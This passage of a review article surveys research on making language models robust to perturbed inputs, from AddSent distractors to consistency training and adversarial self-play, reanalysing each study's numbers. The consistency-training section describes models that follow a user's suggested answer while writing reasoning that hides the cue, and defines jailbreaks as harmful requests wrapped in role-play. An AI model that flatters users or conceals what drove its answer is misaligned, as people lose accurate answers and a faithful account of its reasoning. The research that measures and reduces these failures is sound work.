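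A copy's score on past failures is therefore easier to interpret when compared with its score on the full test than with zero. The copy trained on easy failures solved an average of 58 per cent of past failures and 73 per cent of the full test, so the past failures remained harder for it than other variants. The copy trained on hard failures averaged 82 and 83 per cent, so past failures were almost as easy for it as other variants. This result supports training on hard failures.

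The scores also suggest that training made the model fail some variants it had previously answered correctly. Past failures made up about 31 per cent of the full test. The copy trained on easy failures solved 58 per cent of them, which should have added about 18 points to its score, but it gained only 3.6. It must have lost the other 14 points by failing about one in five of the variants that the model had previously answered correctly. By the same calculation, the copy trained on hard failures gained about 25 points on past failures and lost about 11 on the other variants.

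These estimates are rough because the published counts don't agree. An accuracy of 69.29 per cent on 990 variants leaves 304 failures, but the three subsets contain 399 in total. On FinChain there should be 410 failures, but the subsets contain 486. The subsets may come from a pool of test variants larger than the full test.

Selection doesn't explain the differences between the three copies, since all three were tested on the same past failures and started at zero. But it probably affects even the full test. The search favoured variants that made the untrained model go wrong, so the starting score of 69.3 per cent is lower than it would have been on random variants, and any change to the model could have produced some of the later rise. On the 100 original GSM8K problems, which don't have this bias, the copy trained on hard failures scored 86 per cent, the same as before training, and the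 copy trained on easy failures fell to 79. A sample of 100 is too small to establish small differences, and a model that starts at 86 per cent has little room to improve. The model may also have seen these well-known problems during its original training.

A fairer test would use fresh random variants of the same templates. It would also help to train a control copy of the model for the same number of steps on variants the model already solves. The control's score on past failures would show how much of the jump comes simply from training the model further.

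### Shared templates and random mixtures

Every template that Mondorf and colleagues used in training also appeared in their test set. They describe a split by template into 70 per cent for training and 15 per cent each for tuning and testing, which would naturally mean that no template appears in more than one set, as assumed earlier. The sample counts in their appendix rule this out. They took at most 100 training variants from each template, so the 8,694 training variants required at least 87 templates, but 70 per cent of the 99 templates is only 69. The test set drew on all 99, so they must have divided the variants within each template.

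The test is therefore closer to the training data than held-out items would be. The model had already imitated worked solutions with the same wording and formula. Because the search changes one blank at a time, a test variant may differ from a training variant only in the cook's name. The results can't show whether practice on the peeling problem helps with the telephone problem, and the test uses no new generator or perturbation.

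Shared templates also offer another explanation for why training on hard failures worked. Mondorf and colleagues appear to have ranked the variants from all templates together. Each template has its own mean and covariance, so the same score may mean different things on different templates. If some templates tend to produce high scores, they would supply much of both the hardest training set and the hardest third of the test. The copy trained on hard failures would then do well on that third because it had trained most on those templates. Ranking the variants within each template would rule this out.

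All three training sets consist of failures, so comparing them doesn't show that failures are better training material than other variants. The nearest comparison is with a randomly sampled set, which Mondorf and colleagues call a random data mix without specifying which pool it came from. If it came from the failures alone, it should contain about equal numbers of easy, middle and hard ones. If it came from everything the search explored, it would include many variants that the model could already solve. In either case, training on the random mix beat training on the hard failures by 3.1 points on GSM-Symbolic and 5.3 on FinChain.

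Range seems to have mattered more than difficulty. The best mixture, which drew half its variants from the hard set, beat random sampling by only about 2 points on each dataset. Mondorf and colleagues tried ten mixtures, so the best one probably looks slightly better than it is, although the same mixture came first on both datasets. The additional hard variants helped more on the hardest third of failures, where this mixture beat random sampling by 10.5 points on GSM-Symbolic and 5.6 on FinChain.

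### Writing new problems from a model's errors

In an earlier study, *LLM2LLM*, Lee, Wattanawong and colleagues (2024) compared new examples based only on a model's failures with new examples based on the whole training set. They trained Llama-2-7B, an older Meta model, on a small set of examples and noted which of these it still got wrong. For each error, GPT-3.5 wrote a new example that tested the same idea. The researchers added the new examples to the training set, retrained Llama-2-7B from scratch, and repeated this for ten rounds.

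They compared this with several other ways of enlarging the same set of 100 examples. The table gives accuracy on GSM8K and on CaseHOLD, a set of questions about court rulings.

| How the training set grew | Examples added (GSM8K / CaseHOLD) | GSM8K | CaseHOLD |
|---|---|---|---|
| No additions | 0 / 0 | 1.6% | 28.8% |
| Word-level edits, such as synonyms and deletions | 500 / 200 | 15.2% | 62.2% |
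| Rephrasing of every example, right or wrong | 500 / 200 | 18.1% | 63.4% |
| More real examples from the dataset | 471 / 198 | 19.9% | 37.1% |
| New examples from errors, all in one step | 490 / 276 | 16.3% | 59.9% |
| New examples from errors, over ten rounds | 471 / 198 | 23.7% | 64.5% |

Ten rounds of new examples based on errors gave the best result on both datasets. But when GPT-3.5 wrote all the examples in one step, the method did worse than rephrasing everything, even though the new examples were still based on errors. The benefit seems to come from updating the list of errors as the model improves. The one-step version also asked for several new examples from each error at once, which probably made them more alike and may have contributed to the worse result.

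On CaseHOLD, word-level edits of the same 100 examples raised accuracy to 62.2 per cent, while 198 further real examples raised it only to 37.1 per cent. The edited copies contain no new law, so some of the gain probably reflects something simpler, such as more practice with the expected form of the answer. On TREC, a question-classification dataset, accuracy was higher with real examples (89.2 per cent) than with examples written from errors (78.8 per cent).

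Lee, Wattanawong and colleagues also had GPT-3.5 write new examples from errors on earlier synthetic examples as well as on the original 100. This added 4,302 examples to the GSM8K training set instead of 471, but accuracy fell from 23.8 to 18.3 per cent. They had noticed that some of GPT-3.5's examples contained logical errors, and suggested that reusing these examples could spread the errors. Selecting examples that the model gets wrong would add to the problem, because it favours examples with wrong labels.

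The test questions were unaltered and came from the same datasets as the original examples, so the study measured clean accuracy and doesn't show whether the model became more robust to perturbations. The gain also shrank as the number of original examples grew. With 74 examples from GSM8K, accuracy rose from 1.0 to 19.6 per cent, but with all 7,473 it rose from 36.0 to 41.2 per cent.

### Aiming reinforcement learning at weaknesses

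In *SwS*, Liang, Li and colleagues (2025) applied a similar idea to reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. They first trained Qwen2.5 models on competition mathematics problems and recorded how often each model solved each problem during training. A problem counted as a weakness if the model's success rate on it never reached 50% and was falling. A larger model extracted the concepts underlying these problems, such as distances in three-dimensional space, and wrote new problems that combined them. Topics with higher failure rates received more of the new problems.

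Liang, Li and colleagues had a separate reasoning model supply the answers, and kept a problem only if at least half of that model's attempts agreed. They then kept only problems that the model in training solved on a moderate share of its attempts, for example 25 to 75 per cent. This second filter would remove, for example, an impossible problem about a triangle in which D is the midpoint of BC but BD is 3 longer than DC, because the model never gave the reference answer, 15/2. The filter is less useful when a wrong reference answer matches a mistake the model often makes, because the problem then looks moderately difficult.

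The main control was a copy of the same model trained for the same number of extra steps on the original problems. Across eight mathematics benchmarks, the 7-billion-parameter model averaged 56.7 per cent with the new problems and 46.7 without them, and the 32-billion model averaged 68.4 and 60.7. These averages include single runs of AIME, an American competition with only 30 problems a year. On the 2025 problems, the 32-billion model scored 40.0 per cent against the control's 6.7 in one run, but averaged 31.8 against 24.6 over 32 runs. Using the 32-run averages for both AIME years reduces the overall gain from 7.7 to 4.3 points for the 32-billion model and from 10.0 to 8.3 for the 7-billion model.

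This control doesn't isolate the effect of targeting weaknesses, because one copy of the model received 40,000 new problems with answers from another model, while the other kept training on problems it had already seen. In a second experiment better suited to measuring that effect, Liang and colleagues selected the 40,000 problems from a larger existing collection that were most similar to the model's failures, and compared them with 40,000 chosen at random. The targeted problems gave higher accuracy, both across all the benchmarks and on the competition problems alone.

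Part of that advantage may come from the problems' difficulty. The model soon solved the randomly chosen problems on every attempt, and GRPO gets no training signal from problems the model always solves. Equally hard problems unrelated to the model's weaknesses would have been a useful further control.

A separate test of difficulty used three sets of 40,000 synthetic problems. The model had solved each problem in the simple set in 5 to 7 of 8 attempts, each in the medium set in 3 to 5, and each in the hard set in 1 to 4. Training on simple problems gave the fastest improvement at first, but the gains soon levelled off. Medium and hard problems gave slower gains that lasted longer, and the gains from hard problems lasted longest. The hard set left out problems the model never solved, so this result supports using variants near the limit of what a model can do, but not variants far beyond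 it.

Liang and colleagues also examined past failures, with the kind of control that Mondorf and colleagues lacked. They counted how many earlier failures the copy trained on new problems still got wrong, and did the same for the copy that had continued on the original ones. Any benefit from simply changing the model would appear in both copies. The copy trained on new problems did better in most topics, by 20 per cent in intermediate algebra and 5 per cent in geometry and precalculus. Both copies had the failed problems in their training data, so this measures how well they learned those problems, not how well they handle unseen ones.

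Most of the eight benchmarks came from sources not used in training, so they were further from the training data. They contain ordinary problems written by people, so they again measure clean accuracy. The gains also appear to depend on outside help. When a 14-billion-parameter model wrote, checked and answered its own practice problems, its average rose by only 1.2 points over the control, and its AIME scores over 32 runs fell.

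### Twenty rounds of adversarial writing

People can write difficult examples too. In *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit*, Wallace, Williams and colleagues (2021) studied what happens when people do this for many rounds. The task was natural language inference, in which a model decides whether a statement follows from a passage. An earlier randomised study of question writing had found that one round of adversarial data helped only on adversarial tests.

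Wallace and colleagues limited the task to ten passages so that a model could improve quickly from round to round. Paid writers produced 550 statements per round for 20 rounds under each of three conditions. One group wrote without seeing any model, another tried to fool a fixed model, and a third tried to fool a model that was retrained after every round. Writers in the last two groups earned a bonus each time they fooled the model. Other workers then checked the labels, which left about 7,000 to 7,700 statements per condition. Training used the checked statements whether or not they had fooled the model, so the adversarial sets also included statements the model had classified correctly.

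Wallace and colleagues found that adversarial statements had more varied vocabulary and grammar, and fewer generator markers, than statements written without a model. In the last round, a typical statement written without a model was that Michael Faraday's mother was named Margaret. A writer facing the retrained model wrote that Faraday had at least nine uncles or aunts, which requires counting relatives in the passage.

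For the test, the researchers and five others wrote 1,000 statements about the same passages without a model to fool, and discarded 21 whose labels were unclear. The model trained on ordinary statements was ahead after the first four rounds, but after 20 rounds the model trained on statements written against the retrained opponent made 26 per cent fewer errors, despite having somewhat fewer examples. It also beat the model trained against the fixed opponent. Later work has repeated this comparison between retrained and fixed opponents with language models as the adversaries.

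The early lead for easier material resembles Liang and colleagues' later result with simple mathematics problems. A short experiment may therefore favour easier data that would fall behind in a longer one. This study also had the strictest test of a new source among the four, because experts wrote the test statements independently of the paid writers. However, they all concerned the ten passages used in training, and the model, RoBERTa-large, is far smaller than current language models.

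## Experiments that test on a generator or perturbation not used in training

A small change to a generator can remove most of what a model gained from training on its output. Jia and Liang (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, found this with SQuAD, a dataset of 107,785 questions about Wikipedia paragraphs, each answered by a phrase from the paragraph. They scored answers by F1, which gives partial credit for overlapping words. F1 is the harmonic mean of the proportion of the model's words that are in the correct answer and the proportion of the correct answer's words that the model gave.

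### An extra sentence at the end of the paragraph

Their generator, AddSent, adds a sentence that resembles the question but doesn't answer it. One paragraph describes how Nikola Tesla left for Prague in January 1880, and the question is which city he moved to that year. AddSent builds its sentence in four steps:

1. Alter the question so that the new sentence can't answer it. The program replaces nouns and adjectives with antonyms, and names and numbers with similar ones, so Tesla becomes Tadakatsu and 1880 becomes 1881.
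2. Choose a fake answer of the same type as the real one from a fixed list, such as Chicago for a city.
3. Combine the two with about 50 handwritten rules: "Tadakatsu moved to the city of Chicago in 1881."
4. Have paid workers correct the grammar and discard any sentence that is still ungrammatical or that contradicts the correct answer.

The workers produce up to five versions, and the test counts only the one that lowers the model's score most. Across 16 published models, average F1 fell from 75.4 to 36.4. Human F1 fell from 92.6 to 79.5, partly because people make occasional mistakes and the test counts the worst of several attempts. With a single random sentence, human F1 was 89.2.

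Jia and Liang then trained a model called BiDAF from scratch on both the original and altered paragraphs. They skipped the fourth step for the training data because paying people to edit a sentence for every training question would have cost too much. For a further test, they wrote AddSentMod, which follows the same procedure as AddSent but puts the added sentence at the start of the paragraph and uses different fake answers, such as Charles Babbage instead of Jeff Dean for a person's name.

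| Test | F1 after ordinary training | F1 after training with AddSent examples |
|---|---|---|
| Original paragraphs | 75.8 | 75.1 |
| AddSent | 34.8 | 70.4 |
| AddSentMod | 34.3 | 39.2 |

The gain was 35.6 points on AddSent and 4.9 on AddSentMod, a retained gain of about 0.14. Clean accuracy barely changed, so a test on ordinary questions would not have revealed the failure. Jia and Liang concluded that the model had probably only learned to ignore the last sentence and reject the usual fake answers. The position of the added sentence and the choice of fake answers are both generator markers. As in the toy model of a marker, the failure appeared only when new text kept the old style without those markers.

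### Varying the position and the fake answers

AddSentMod changes two things at once, so results on it don't show how much each change matters. In *Robust Machine Comprehension Models via Adversarial Training*, Wang and Bansal (2018) tested the changes separately, using a stronger reading-comprehension model. They also wrote a new generator, AddSentDiverse, which puts the added sentence at a random place in the paragraph and draws the fake answer from all answers of the same type in SQuAD's training data. In each case, altered paragraphs made up 20 per cent of the training data.

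| Training data | Original paragraphs | AddSent (sentence at end) | Sentence at start | Sentence at random place | AddSentMod (start, new fake answers) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original only | 84.7 | 42.5 | 41.5 | 40.5 | 42.0 |
| With AddSent | 83.8 | 79.6 | 52.0 | 59.0 | 46.9 |
| With AddSentDiverse | 83.5 | 77.0 | 77.5 | 76.0 | 77.1 |

The model trained on AddSent had a retained gain of 0.13 on AddSentMod, almost the same as BiDAF's. Most of the loss came from moving the added sentence from the end of the paragraph to the start, which lowered F1 by 27.6 points. Changing the fake answers as well lowered it by another 5.1.

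Training on AddSentDiverse removed nearly all of this gap but lowered performance on the original paragraphs by about 1.2 points. This is weaker evidence of generalisation than it looks, because AddSentDiverse puts sentences anywhere in the paragraph, including at the start, where AddSentMod puts them. AddSentMod is therefore no longer far from the training data.

A less prominent result is better evidence. Wang and Bansal trained one copy of the model only on paragraphs with a fake sentence inserted in the middle. It scored 74.7 when the fake sentence was at the end and 74.3 when it was at the start, close to the 76.3 and 77.4 of a copy trained on random positions. Copies trained with the fake sentence at one end did much worse when it was at the other, scoring 60.2 and 52.0. The difference is probably that real answers are often in the middle of a paragraph too, so the model can't learn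 to identify a fake sentence there by its position. If so, a generator doesn't have to cover every position as long as the positions it uses don't reveal which sentence is fake.

All these tests still used AddSent's rules for turning a question into a misleading statement, so the model was never tested on distracting sentences composed by a method not used in training.

Wang and Bansal also told the model, for each word in the question or paragraph, whether the other text contained a synonym or antonym of it. With ordinary training, this raised F1 on AddSent only from 42.5 to 44.6, presumably because ordinary questions seldom require a model to distinguish "domestic" from "foreign". With AddSentDiverse training, it raised F1 from 77.0 to 78.9 and brought the score on original paragraphs back to 84.5. About two thirds of the remaining errors were on questions that the model had got wrong even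 without the added sentence.

These reading-comprehension models are much smaller than today's language models. Li and colleagues have since tested a language model on corruptions written by GPT-5, a generator not used in training.

### Uneven protection between word-level attacks

The generator in the AddSent experiments could choose from only a handful of sentences per question. Attacks that search much longer are harder to withstand. *Generating Fluent Adversarial Examples for Natural Languages* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2020) compared two such attacks on a small neural network that labels film reviews as positive or negative. Both attacks change words until the label flips, and both may query the network thousands of times per review.

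The older of the two, a genetic attack, keeps a population of altered reviews, replaces words with similar ones, and retains the versions that come closest to fooling the classifier while still looking plausible to a language model. The other, which Zhang and colleagues introduced, uses Metropolis-Hastings sampling. It proposes to replace, insert or delete one word at a time and scores each version x of the review as

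score(x) = (probability of x under a language model) × (probability that the classifier gives x the wrong label)

If the attack is equally likely to propose a change and its reverse, it always accepts a change that raises the score and accepts a change that halves the score half the time. Accepting some changes that lower the score lets it escape dead ends, while it still tends towards fluent text that the classifier gets wrong.

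The genetic attack and the Metropolis-Hastings attack each succeeded on 98.7 per cent of the reviews they tried. Zhang and colleagues then retrained the classifier with examples from one attack at a time and ran both attacks anew against each retrained classifier. Training on the genetic attack cut that attack's success rate to 93.8 per cent, but the Metropolis-Hastings attack's rate rose to 99.6 per cent. Training on the Metropolis-Hastings attack cut its own rate to 95.7 per cent and the genetic attack's to 93.0 per cent. The retained gain, which is the drop in the unseen attack's success rate divided by the drop for the attack used in training, was therefore about −0.2 after training on the genetic attack and 1.9 after training on the Metropolis-Hastings attack.

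They attribute this to fluency. A classifier can fit clumsy examples by changing how it treats text that nobody would write, without changing how it treats real sentences. The evidence for this explanation is mixed. A version of the Metropolis-Hastings attack that uses the classifier's gradient produced the most fluent reviews, as measured by their probability under the GPT-2 language model. Yet after the classifier was trained on those reviews, that version still succeeded every time, and the success rate of the ordinary Metropolis-Hastings attack fell only to 97.5 per cent.

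The types of edits each attack makes are another possible explanation. The ordinary Metropolis-Hastings attack inserts, deletes and replaces words, while the genetic attack only replaces them. Training on the Metropolis-Hastings attack therefore covers replacements too, but training on the genetic attack leaves out insertions and deletions. If so, the genetically trained classifier failed partly because it faced types of edits it hadn't been trained on, and not only because the generator was new.

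Either way, the protection was slight, since every attack still succeeded on more than 92 per cent of reviews. A model can do well on a fixed set of variants from a new generator and still be easily fooled by anyone who can search for new variants by testing them on the trained model.

The Metropolis-Hastings attack also shows how a free-form generator can mislabel its variants. In a separate experiment with pairs of sentences, the first sentence of one pair describes a man holding a microphone in front of his mouth. The attack changed the second sentence from "a male has a device near his mouth" to "a man has a device near his car". The classifier had labelled the original second sentence as following from the first, but it labelled the altered one as possibly true or false. This counted as a successful attack, although the new label is correct. For film reviews, Zhang and colleagues banned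 changes to emotional words such as "great" and to negations such as "not". When volunteers labelled a sample of the altered reviews as positive or negative, nearly all the reviews kept their original label.

### How practice on one kind of edit affects another

If training on one generator may not protect against a close relative, protection against a different perturbation seems less likely still. Gupta, Pandya and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Concurrent Robustness of Language Models Across Diverse Challenge Sets*, measured this for five perturbations. The task was to decide whether a statement is true, false or undecidable given a table of facts. For a table about the comic *Case Closed*, which started in 2018, they altered statements in ways such as these:

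- *Typing errors*: "comic series" becomes "comci series".
- *Negation*: "is a long-term comic series" becomes "isn't a long-term comic series".
- *Numbers*: "has run over 5 years" becomes "has run over 10 years".
- *Places*: the publisher Shogakukan Asia becomes Shogakukan UK.
- *Paraphrase*: the statement says the same thing in other words.

They started from RoBERTa-large, a 2019 language model, which had already been trained on ordinary statements of this type. They then trained five copies, each on 500 statements with a single kind of edit. The first row below gives the starting accuracy in per cent, and the other rows give the change in percentage points after training.

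| Trained on | Typing errors | Negation | Numbers | Places | Paraphrase | Unaltered statements |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting accuracy | 57.3 | 46.9 | 67.2 | 70.2 | 67.1 | 72.7 |
| Typing errors | +1.9 | −3.2 | −2.9 | −4.2 | +1.2 | +2.6 |
| Negation | −4.5 | +25.0 | +2.4 | −0.5 | −4.7 | −5.8 |
| Numbers | −10.0 | +2.7 | +18.2 | +12.8 | −9.5 | −10.7 |
| Places | −9.9 | +7.0 | +17.4 | +15.9 | −13.6 | −16.9 |
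| Paraphrase | +1.0 | −6.1 | +3.1 | −2.4 | −0.3 | +0.8 |

Of the 20 scores on a held-out perturbation, 12 fell. With about 1,000 test statements of each kind, a change of less than about 4 points could be due to chance, which leaves three clear improvements. Training on numbers helped with places (a retained gain of 0.70), and training on places helped with numbers (1.09) and somewhat with negation. The copies of the model trained on numbers and on places also lost the most on typing errors, paraphrases and unaltered statements.

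A generator marker could produce this pattern. Changing a number or a place usually makes a true statement false, whereas typing errors and paraphrases don't change the answer. A model trained only on changed numbers may learn to answer "false" more often. It would then do better on changed places and worse on statements that are still true, without getting better at reading tables. Reporting accuracy separately for each of the three answers would show whether this happened.

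Gupta and colleagues trained a copy of the model on negation, numbers and places together, and accuracy on the held-out paraphrases fell further with more training data. It fell from 67.1 to 59.6 per cent with 100 statements of each kind, and to 53.9 per cent with 500. Accuracy on unaltered statements fell to 58.0 per cent. Averaged over perturbations, training on 500 of each raised scores on the three trained kinds by about 18 points and lowered them on the two held-out kinds by about 11, a retained gain of roughly −0.6.

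Training on a mix of all five perturbations avoided most of the harm. With 500 statements of each, accuracy rose by 19 points on negation, 15 on numbers and 10 on places, and changed by less than 2 points on typing errors, paraphrases and unaltered statements. Including typing errors and paraphrases seems to have stopped the model from concluding that an altered statement is false. On tables about unfamiliar subjects, accuracy on unaltered statements still fell from 62.3 to 59.2 per cent.

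Gupta and colleagues also tested the mixed-trained copies on a sixth perturbation, swapped words, as in "Josh Groban was inside born of the U.S." The model scored 79 per cent before any of this training, 73.4 per cent after training on 100 statements of each kind, and 74.6 per cent after training on 500. They describe the rise from 73.4 to 74.6 per cent as better robustness to unseen perturbations. The test had about 100 statements, so the drop from 79 per cent may be chance, but there is no sign of a gain over the model's original score.

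For larger models they mostly used prompts instead of training. Each prompt described one perturbation to GPT-3.5 and included worked examples of it. The prompt about typing errors raised average accuracy over the five perturbations from 57.6 to 67.1 per cent, with clear gains on perturbations it did not mention. But worked examples of unaltered statements raised it to 64.2 per cent, and the prompts about the other four perturbations all did worse than that, so most of the apparent transfer came from having any worked examples at all.

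### Ordinary fine-tuning as a control

The same comparison with ordinary examples also changes how to interpret the results of a recent programming study. In *Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models for Code Tasks*, Liu, Foundjem and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned open code models with one to seven billion parameters on about 30,000 programming instructions. In some training sets, they altered the English wording of the instructions with nine methods that changed characters (such as typing errors and letter case), words (such as synonyms) or sentences (such as tense). They tested the models on 161 problems from HumanEval, a set of short Python exercises, and counted a solution as correct if it passed the exercise's tests.

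To measure robustness, they used relative degradation, the share of clean accuracy that a model loses on altered instructions:

relative degradation = (clean accuracy − perturbed accuracy) / clean accuracy

The averages below cover six base models, two of which are the same CodeLlama model at different numerical precision.

| Average, in per cent | Base models | Ordinary fine-tuning | Fine-tuning on altered instructions |
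|---|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 26.1 | 30.9 | 29.9 |
| Accuracy on altered instructions | 6.2 | 26.3 | 26.8 |
| Relative degradation | 78.2 | 12.8 | 8.2 |

Ordinary fine-tuning produced most of the improvement over the base models. It accounted for 65.4 points of the 70-point fall in relative degradation and 20.1 of the 20.6 points of accuracy gained on altered instructions. Altering the training instructions added only half a point of accuracy on altered instructions, where it should have helped most, and lowered clean accuracy by a full point. That half point depends on one of the six base models, CodeLlama at full precision, which gained 3.9 points. The other five lost slightly on average.

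A plausible reason is that the base models had learned to continue text, not to follow instructions, so they could not handle instructions that contained errors. Training on any instructions, with or without errors, would then fix most of the problem.

Relative degradation can also improve when a model gets worse. Fine-tuning StarCoderBase-1B on altered instead of ordinary instructions lowered its accuracy from 21.3 to 20.2 per cent on clean instructions and from 17.9 to 17.7 per cent on altered ones. Because clean accuracy fell more, relative degradation fell from 16.0 to 12.4 per cent, and the model counts as more robust by this measure.

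None of these averages involves a held-out perturbation, because the training and test instructions both mixed all nine methods. However, Liu and colleagues also trained copies of StarCoderBase-1B, each on a single level, and tested them on the other levels. The table gives the accuracy of each copy in per cent.

| Fine-tuned on | Clean test | Altered characters | Altered words | Altered sentences |
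|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary instructions | 21.3 | 14.3 | 18.4 | 18.9 |
| Altered characters | 17.9 | 15.6 | 15.2 | 16.6 |
| Altered words | 17.1 | 14.5 | 16.5 | 16.8 |
| Altered sentences | 20.7 | 15.2 | 17.6 | 20.0 |
| All three levels | 20.2 | 16.6 | 18.5 | 19.2 |

In four of the six tests on a held-out level, the copy fine-tuned on ordinary instructions did better than the one fine-tuned on alterations. The largest difference, 3.2 points, is about five problems, so none of these comparisons is conclusive on its own. But they give no reason to expect training on one level to help with another, and training on altered words didn't even help with altered words. Clean accuracy was 3.4 points lower after training on altered characters, 4.2 lower after words and 0.6 lower after sentences.

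Results were much the same when the test perturbation was closer to the one used in training. Among the character-level methods, Liu and colleagues single out training on changes of case for its steady accuracy on typing errors (17.3 per cent) and swapped letters (18.1 per cent), but ordinary fine-tuning did slightly better on both (17.5 and 18.7 per cent). The exception was the test on changed case, where training on either typing errors or swapped letters beat ordinary fine-tuning by more than a percentage point.

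Some alterations may also have changed the task. One HumanEval exercise asks the model to check whether any two numbers in a list are closer together than a threshold. The altered version that Liu and colleagues print, "any two numbers are closer together than the given threshold", can also mean that every pair must be close. A model that reads it that way would fail the original tests.

### Misleading cues and consistency training

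Better evidence of transfer to held-out perturbations comes from a method that doesn't require correct answers. Chua, Rees and colleagues (2024), in *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought*, studied prompts containing a cue that favours a particular answer, such as a user's statement of which option they think is right. Language models often give the answer the cue favours and write reasoning to support it without mentioning the cue.

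Their method first asks the model a multiple-choice question without any cue and saves its reasoning and answer. It then adds a cue pointing to a randomly chosen option and trains the model to give the saved response anyway. The training rewards giving the same response with and without the cue, even when that response is wrong.

Chua and colleagues chose the option the user suggests at random. If the suggestion were always wrong in training, the model could learn to avoid whatever the user suggests. They also had GPT-4 write 64 paraphrases of the suggestion and varied where it appeared in the prompt.

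They trained GPT-3.5 Turbo on this one cue and tested it on eight others, using questions from datasets not used in training. For most cues, they measured how much more often the model chose a particular wrong answer when the cue pointed to it. For "Are you sure?" and for the order of options, they measured how often the model changed its answer. They also trained a control copy for the same amount on its own responses to prompts without cues.

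| Cue | Effect before training | Control | Consistency training |
|---|---|---|---|
| User suggests an answer (used in training) | 23% | 16% | 3% |
| User asks "Are you sure?" | 50% | 39% | 17% |
| Model must explain a wrong answer already placed in its reply | 33% | 32% | 25% |
| Prompt includes the same question with a wrong answer | 36% | 28% | 10% |
| Prompt includes an argument for a wrong answer | 67% | 72% | 59% |
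| Black square marks the right answer in examples, then a wrong one | 52% | 34% | 21% |
| Examples judge bets in a way that matches how they turned out | 34% | 33% | 25% |
| Irrelevant fact about the letters in one option | 14% | 12% | 6% |
| Order of two texts to compare | 51% | 48% | 49% |
| Average of the eight cues not used in training | 43% | 38% | 27% |

The effect fell by 20 points for the trained cue and by an average of 16 for the others, a retained gain of 0.8. That ratio overstates the transfer because the other cues had a much larger effect before training. Training removed 86 per cent of the trained cue's effect and 37 per cent of the others', compared with 28 and 12 per cent for the control. After subtracting the control's percentages, a little over two fifths of the benefit carried over to the other cues.

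The robustness also extends to some cues that have little in common with a user's suggestion. The black square comes with no claim about which answer is right, and the model has to pick up the pattern from examples. The irrelevant fact resembles the sentence about small shrimp, since in both cases the model has to ignore a true statement that is irrelevant to the question.

Consistency training did no better than the control when the cue was the order of two texts, which adds no words that the model could learn to ignore. It also failed on the wrong argument, where Chua and colleagues suggest that the model copies faulty steps from the prompt instead of fixing on an answer. This cue is the closest of the nine to a corrupted partial solution, so the failure gives little reason to expect that learning to ignore suggestions would help a model recover from errors in its working.

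Varying the training cue helped here, as it had for AddSent. Training on paraphrases of the user's suggestion removed 37 per cent of the effect of the other cues, but training on a single phrasing removed only 20 per cent. Since the control removed 12 per cent, using a single phrasing lost about two thirds of the benefit beyond the control.

In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025), Irpan, Turner and colleagues applied the method to newer models at Google DeepMind, including Gemini 2.5 Flash. They also tried making the model's internal activity consistent instead of its responses. In a preliminary test, they recorded the hidden states of Gemma 2 2B, a small open model, on questions without a cue and copied them over the hidden states for the same questions with a cue. The model then resisted the user's wrong suggestion on 86 per cent of questions, up from 49 per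 cent. Copying the states of a single layer raised the share only to 65 per cent.

Their training method builds this substitution into the model. It minimises

average over layers l and positions t of ‖h(t, l, with cue) − h₀(t, l, without cue)‖²

where h is the hidden state of the model in training and h₀ is the hidden state of the original model, which stays fixed as the target. The average covers only the final stretch of text that both prompts share, because training on every position proved unstable. Training on responses and training on hidden states reduced *sycophancy*, the tendency to agree with the user's opinion, about equally well. Training on responses worked better against jailbreaks, prompts that wrap a harmful request in something like a role-play so that the model complies.

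The sycophancy test used new questions from MMLU, a large multiple-choice benchmark, but the cue was again a user who suggests an answer. The test therefore confirms that resistance to a trained cue extends to new questions in newer models, but it adds no evidence about held-out cues. Irpan and colleagues also describe training prompts in which the user prefers an incorrect answer, although they say they followed Chua and colleagues' set-up, where the suggestion is sometimes right. If the suggestions in training were always wrong, the models could have learned to reject any suggestion, and they would then score well on a test that contains only wrong ones. Adding correct suggestions to the test would show whether the models had become indifferent to the user's opinion or biased against it.

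Training on responses did not reduce clean accuracy, measured on MMLU questions without a cue, and raised it by about two standard errors for the two largest Gemma models. Training the same models to imitate answers from the older GPT-3.5 Turbo gave worse results, which suggests that some of the loss in clean accuracy during fine-tuning is caused by the quality of the answers a model copies rather than the altered prompts.

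## Reinforcement learning against an adversary that adapts

A model trained against a fixed generator can learn that generator's patterns. Training the generator alongside the model should make this harder, because once the model can handle one kind of variant, the generator has to find another. Two studies from 2026 did this with reinforcement learning, using one language model in both roles. Both report gains on generators and perturbations absent from training, though in each study some of the gain may come from something other than the adversary.

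### A model that corrupts its own solutions

In Li and colleagues' method, GASP (guided adversarial self-play), the model writes a misleading passage that goes into one of its own correct solutions. The model is prompted to lightly edit the original text so that at least one mathematical statement becomes false, such as by changing 10 − 1 = 9 to 10 − 1 = 8. The edit must not give a final answer or mention that anything is wrong.

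The model then has to continue from the corrupted text, with no warning that it contains an error. Each corruption leads to two rewards:

reward for solving = 1 if the final answer is correct, otherwise 0

reward for corrupting = 1 − reward for solving

GRPO trains the same parameters on both rewards. The model alternates between five training steps as the solver and five as the corrupter, starting as the solver.

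Early in training, successful recoveries can be too rare for GRPO to learn from. If the model recovers with probability p, a group of G attempts contains at least one success with probability 1 − (1 − p)^G. Li and colleagues used groups of 64, so with a recovery rate of 0.1 per cent only about 6 per cent of groups would contain a success. To get past this, they added a second term to the solver's objective:

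objective = GRPO objective + λ × log P(repair | problem, partial solution, corrupted passage)

The model is given both the original passage and the corrupted one, and writes a repair of one to four sentences that identifies the mistake and returns to the correct path. Training then makes that repair more probable when the model is given only the corrupted passage. This adds a small amount of supervised fine-tuning on the model's own repairs. Its weight λ starts at 0.07 for most of the models and shrinks to zero by the end of training.

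In the main test, GPT-5 wrote corruptions into solutions to GSM8K problems. Before training against the adversary, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small model trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, recovered 12.4 per cent of the time. Training raised this to 34.4 per cent without the repair term and 95.6 per cent with it. The other three models, with up to eight billion parameters, reached 37 to 44 per cent without the repair term and more than 98 per cent with it.

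Repairs written by GPT-5 helped much less than the model's own, raising the small model's recovery rate only to 52.7 per cent. Li and colleagues explain this with an approximation for how much a small training step on one repair improves the recovery rate:

improvement ≈ step size × P(repair) × P(correct answer after the repair) × ‖gradient of log P(repair)‖²

A repair the model would hardly ever write has a tiny P(repair), so by this formula the model learns little from it. The comparison assumes that both kinds of repair have gradients of similar size. But Li and colleagues warn that imitating improbable text can cause larger gradients, which would offset some of the difference.

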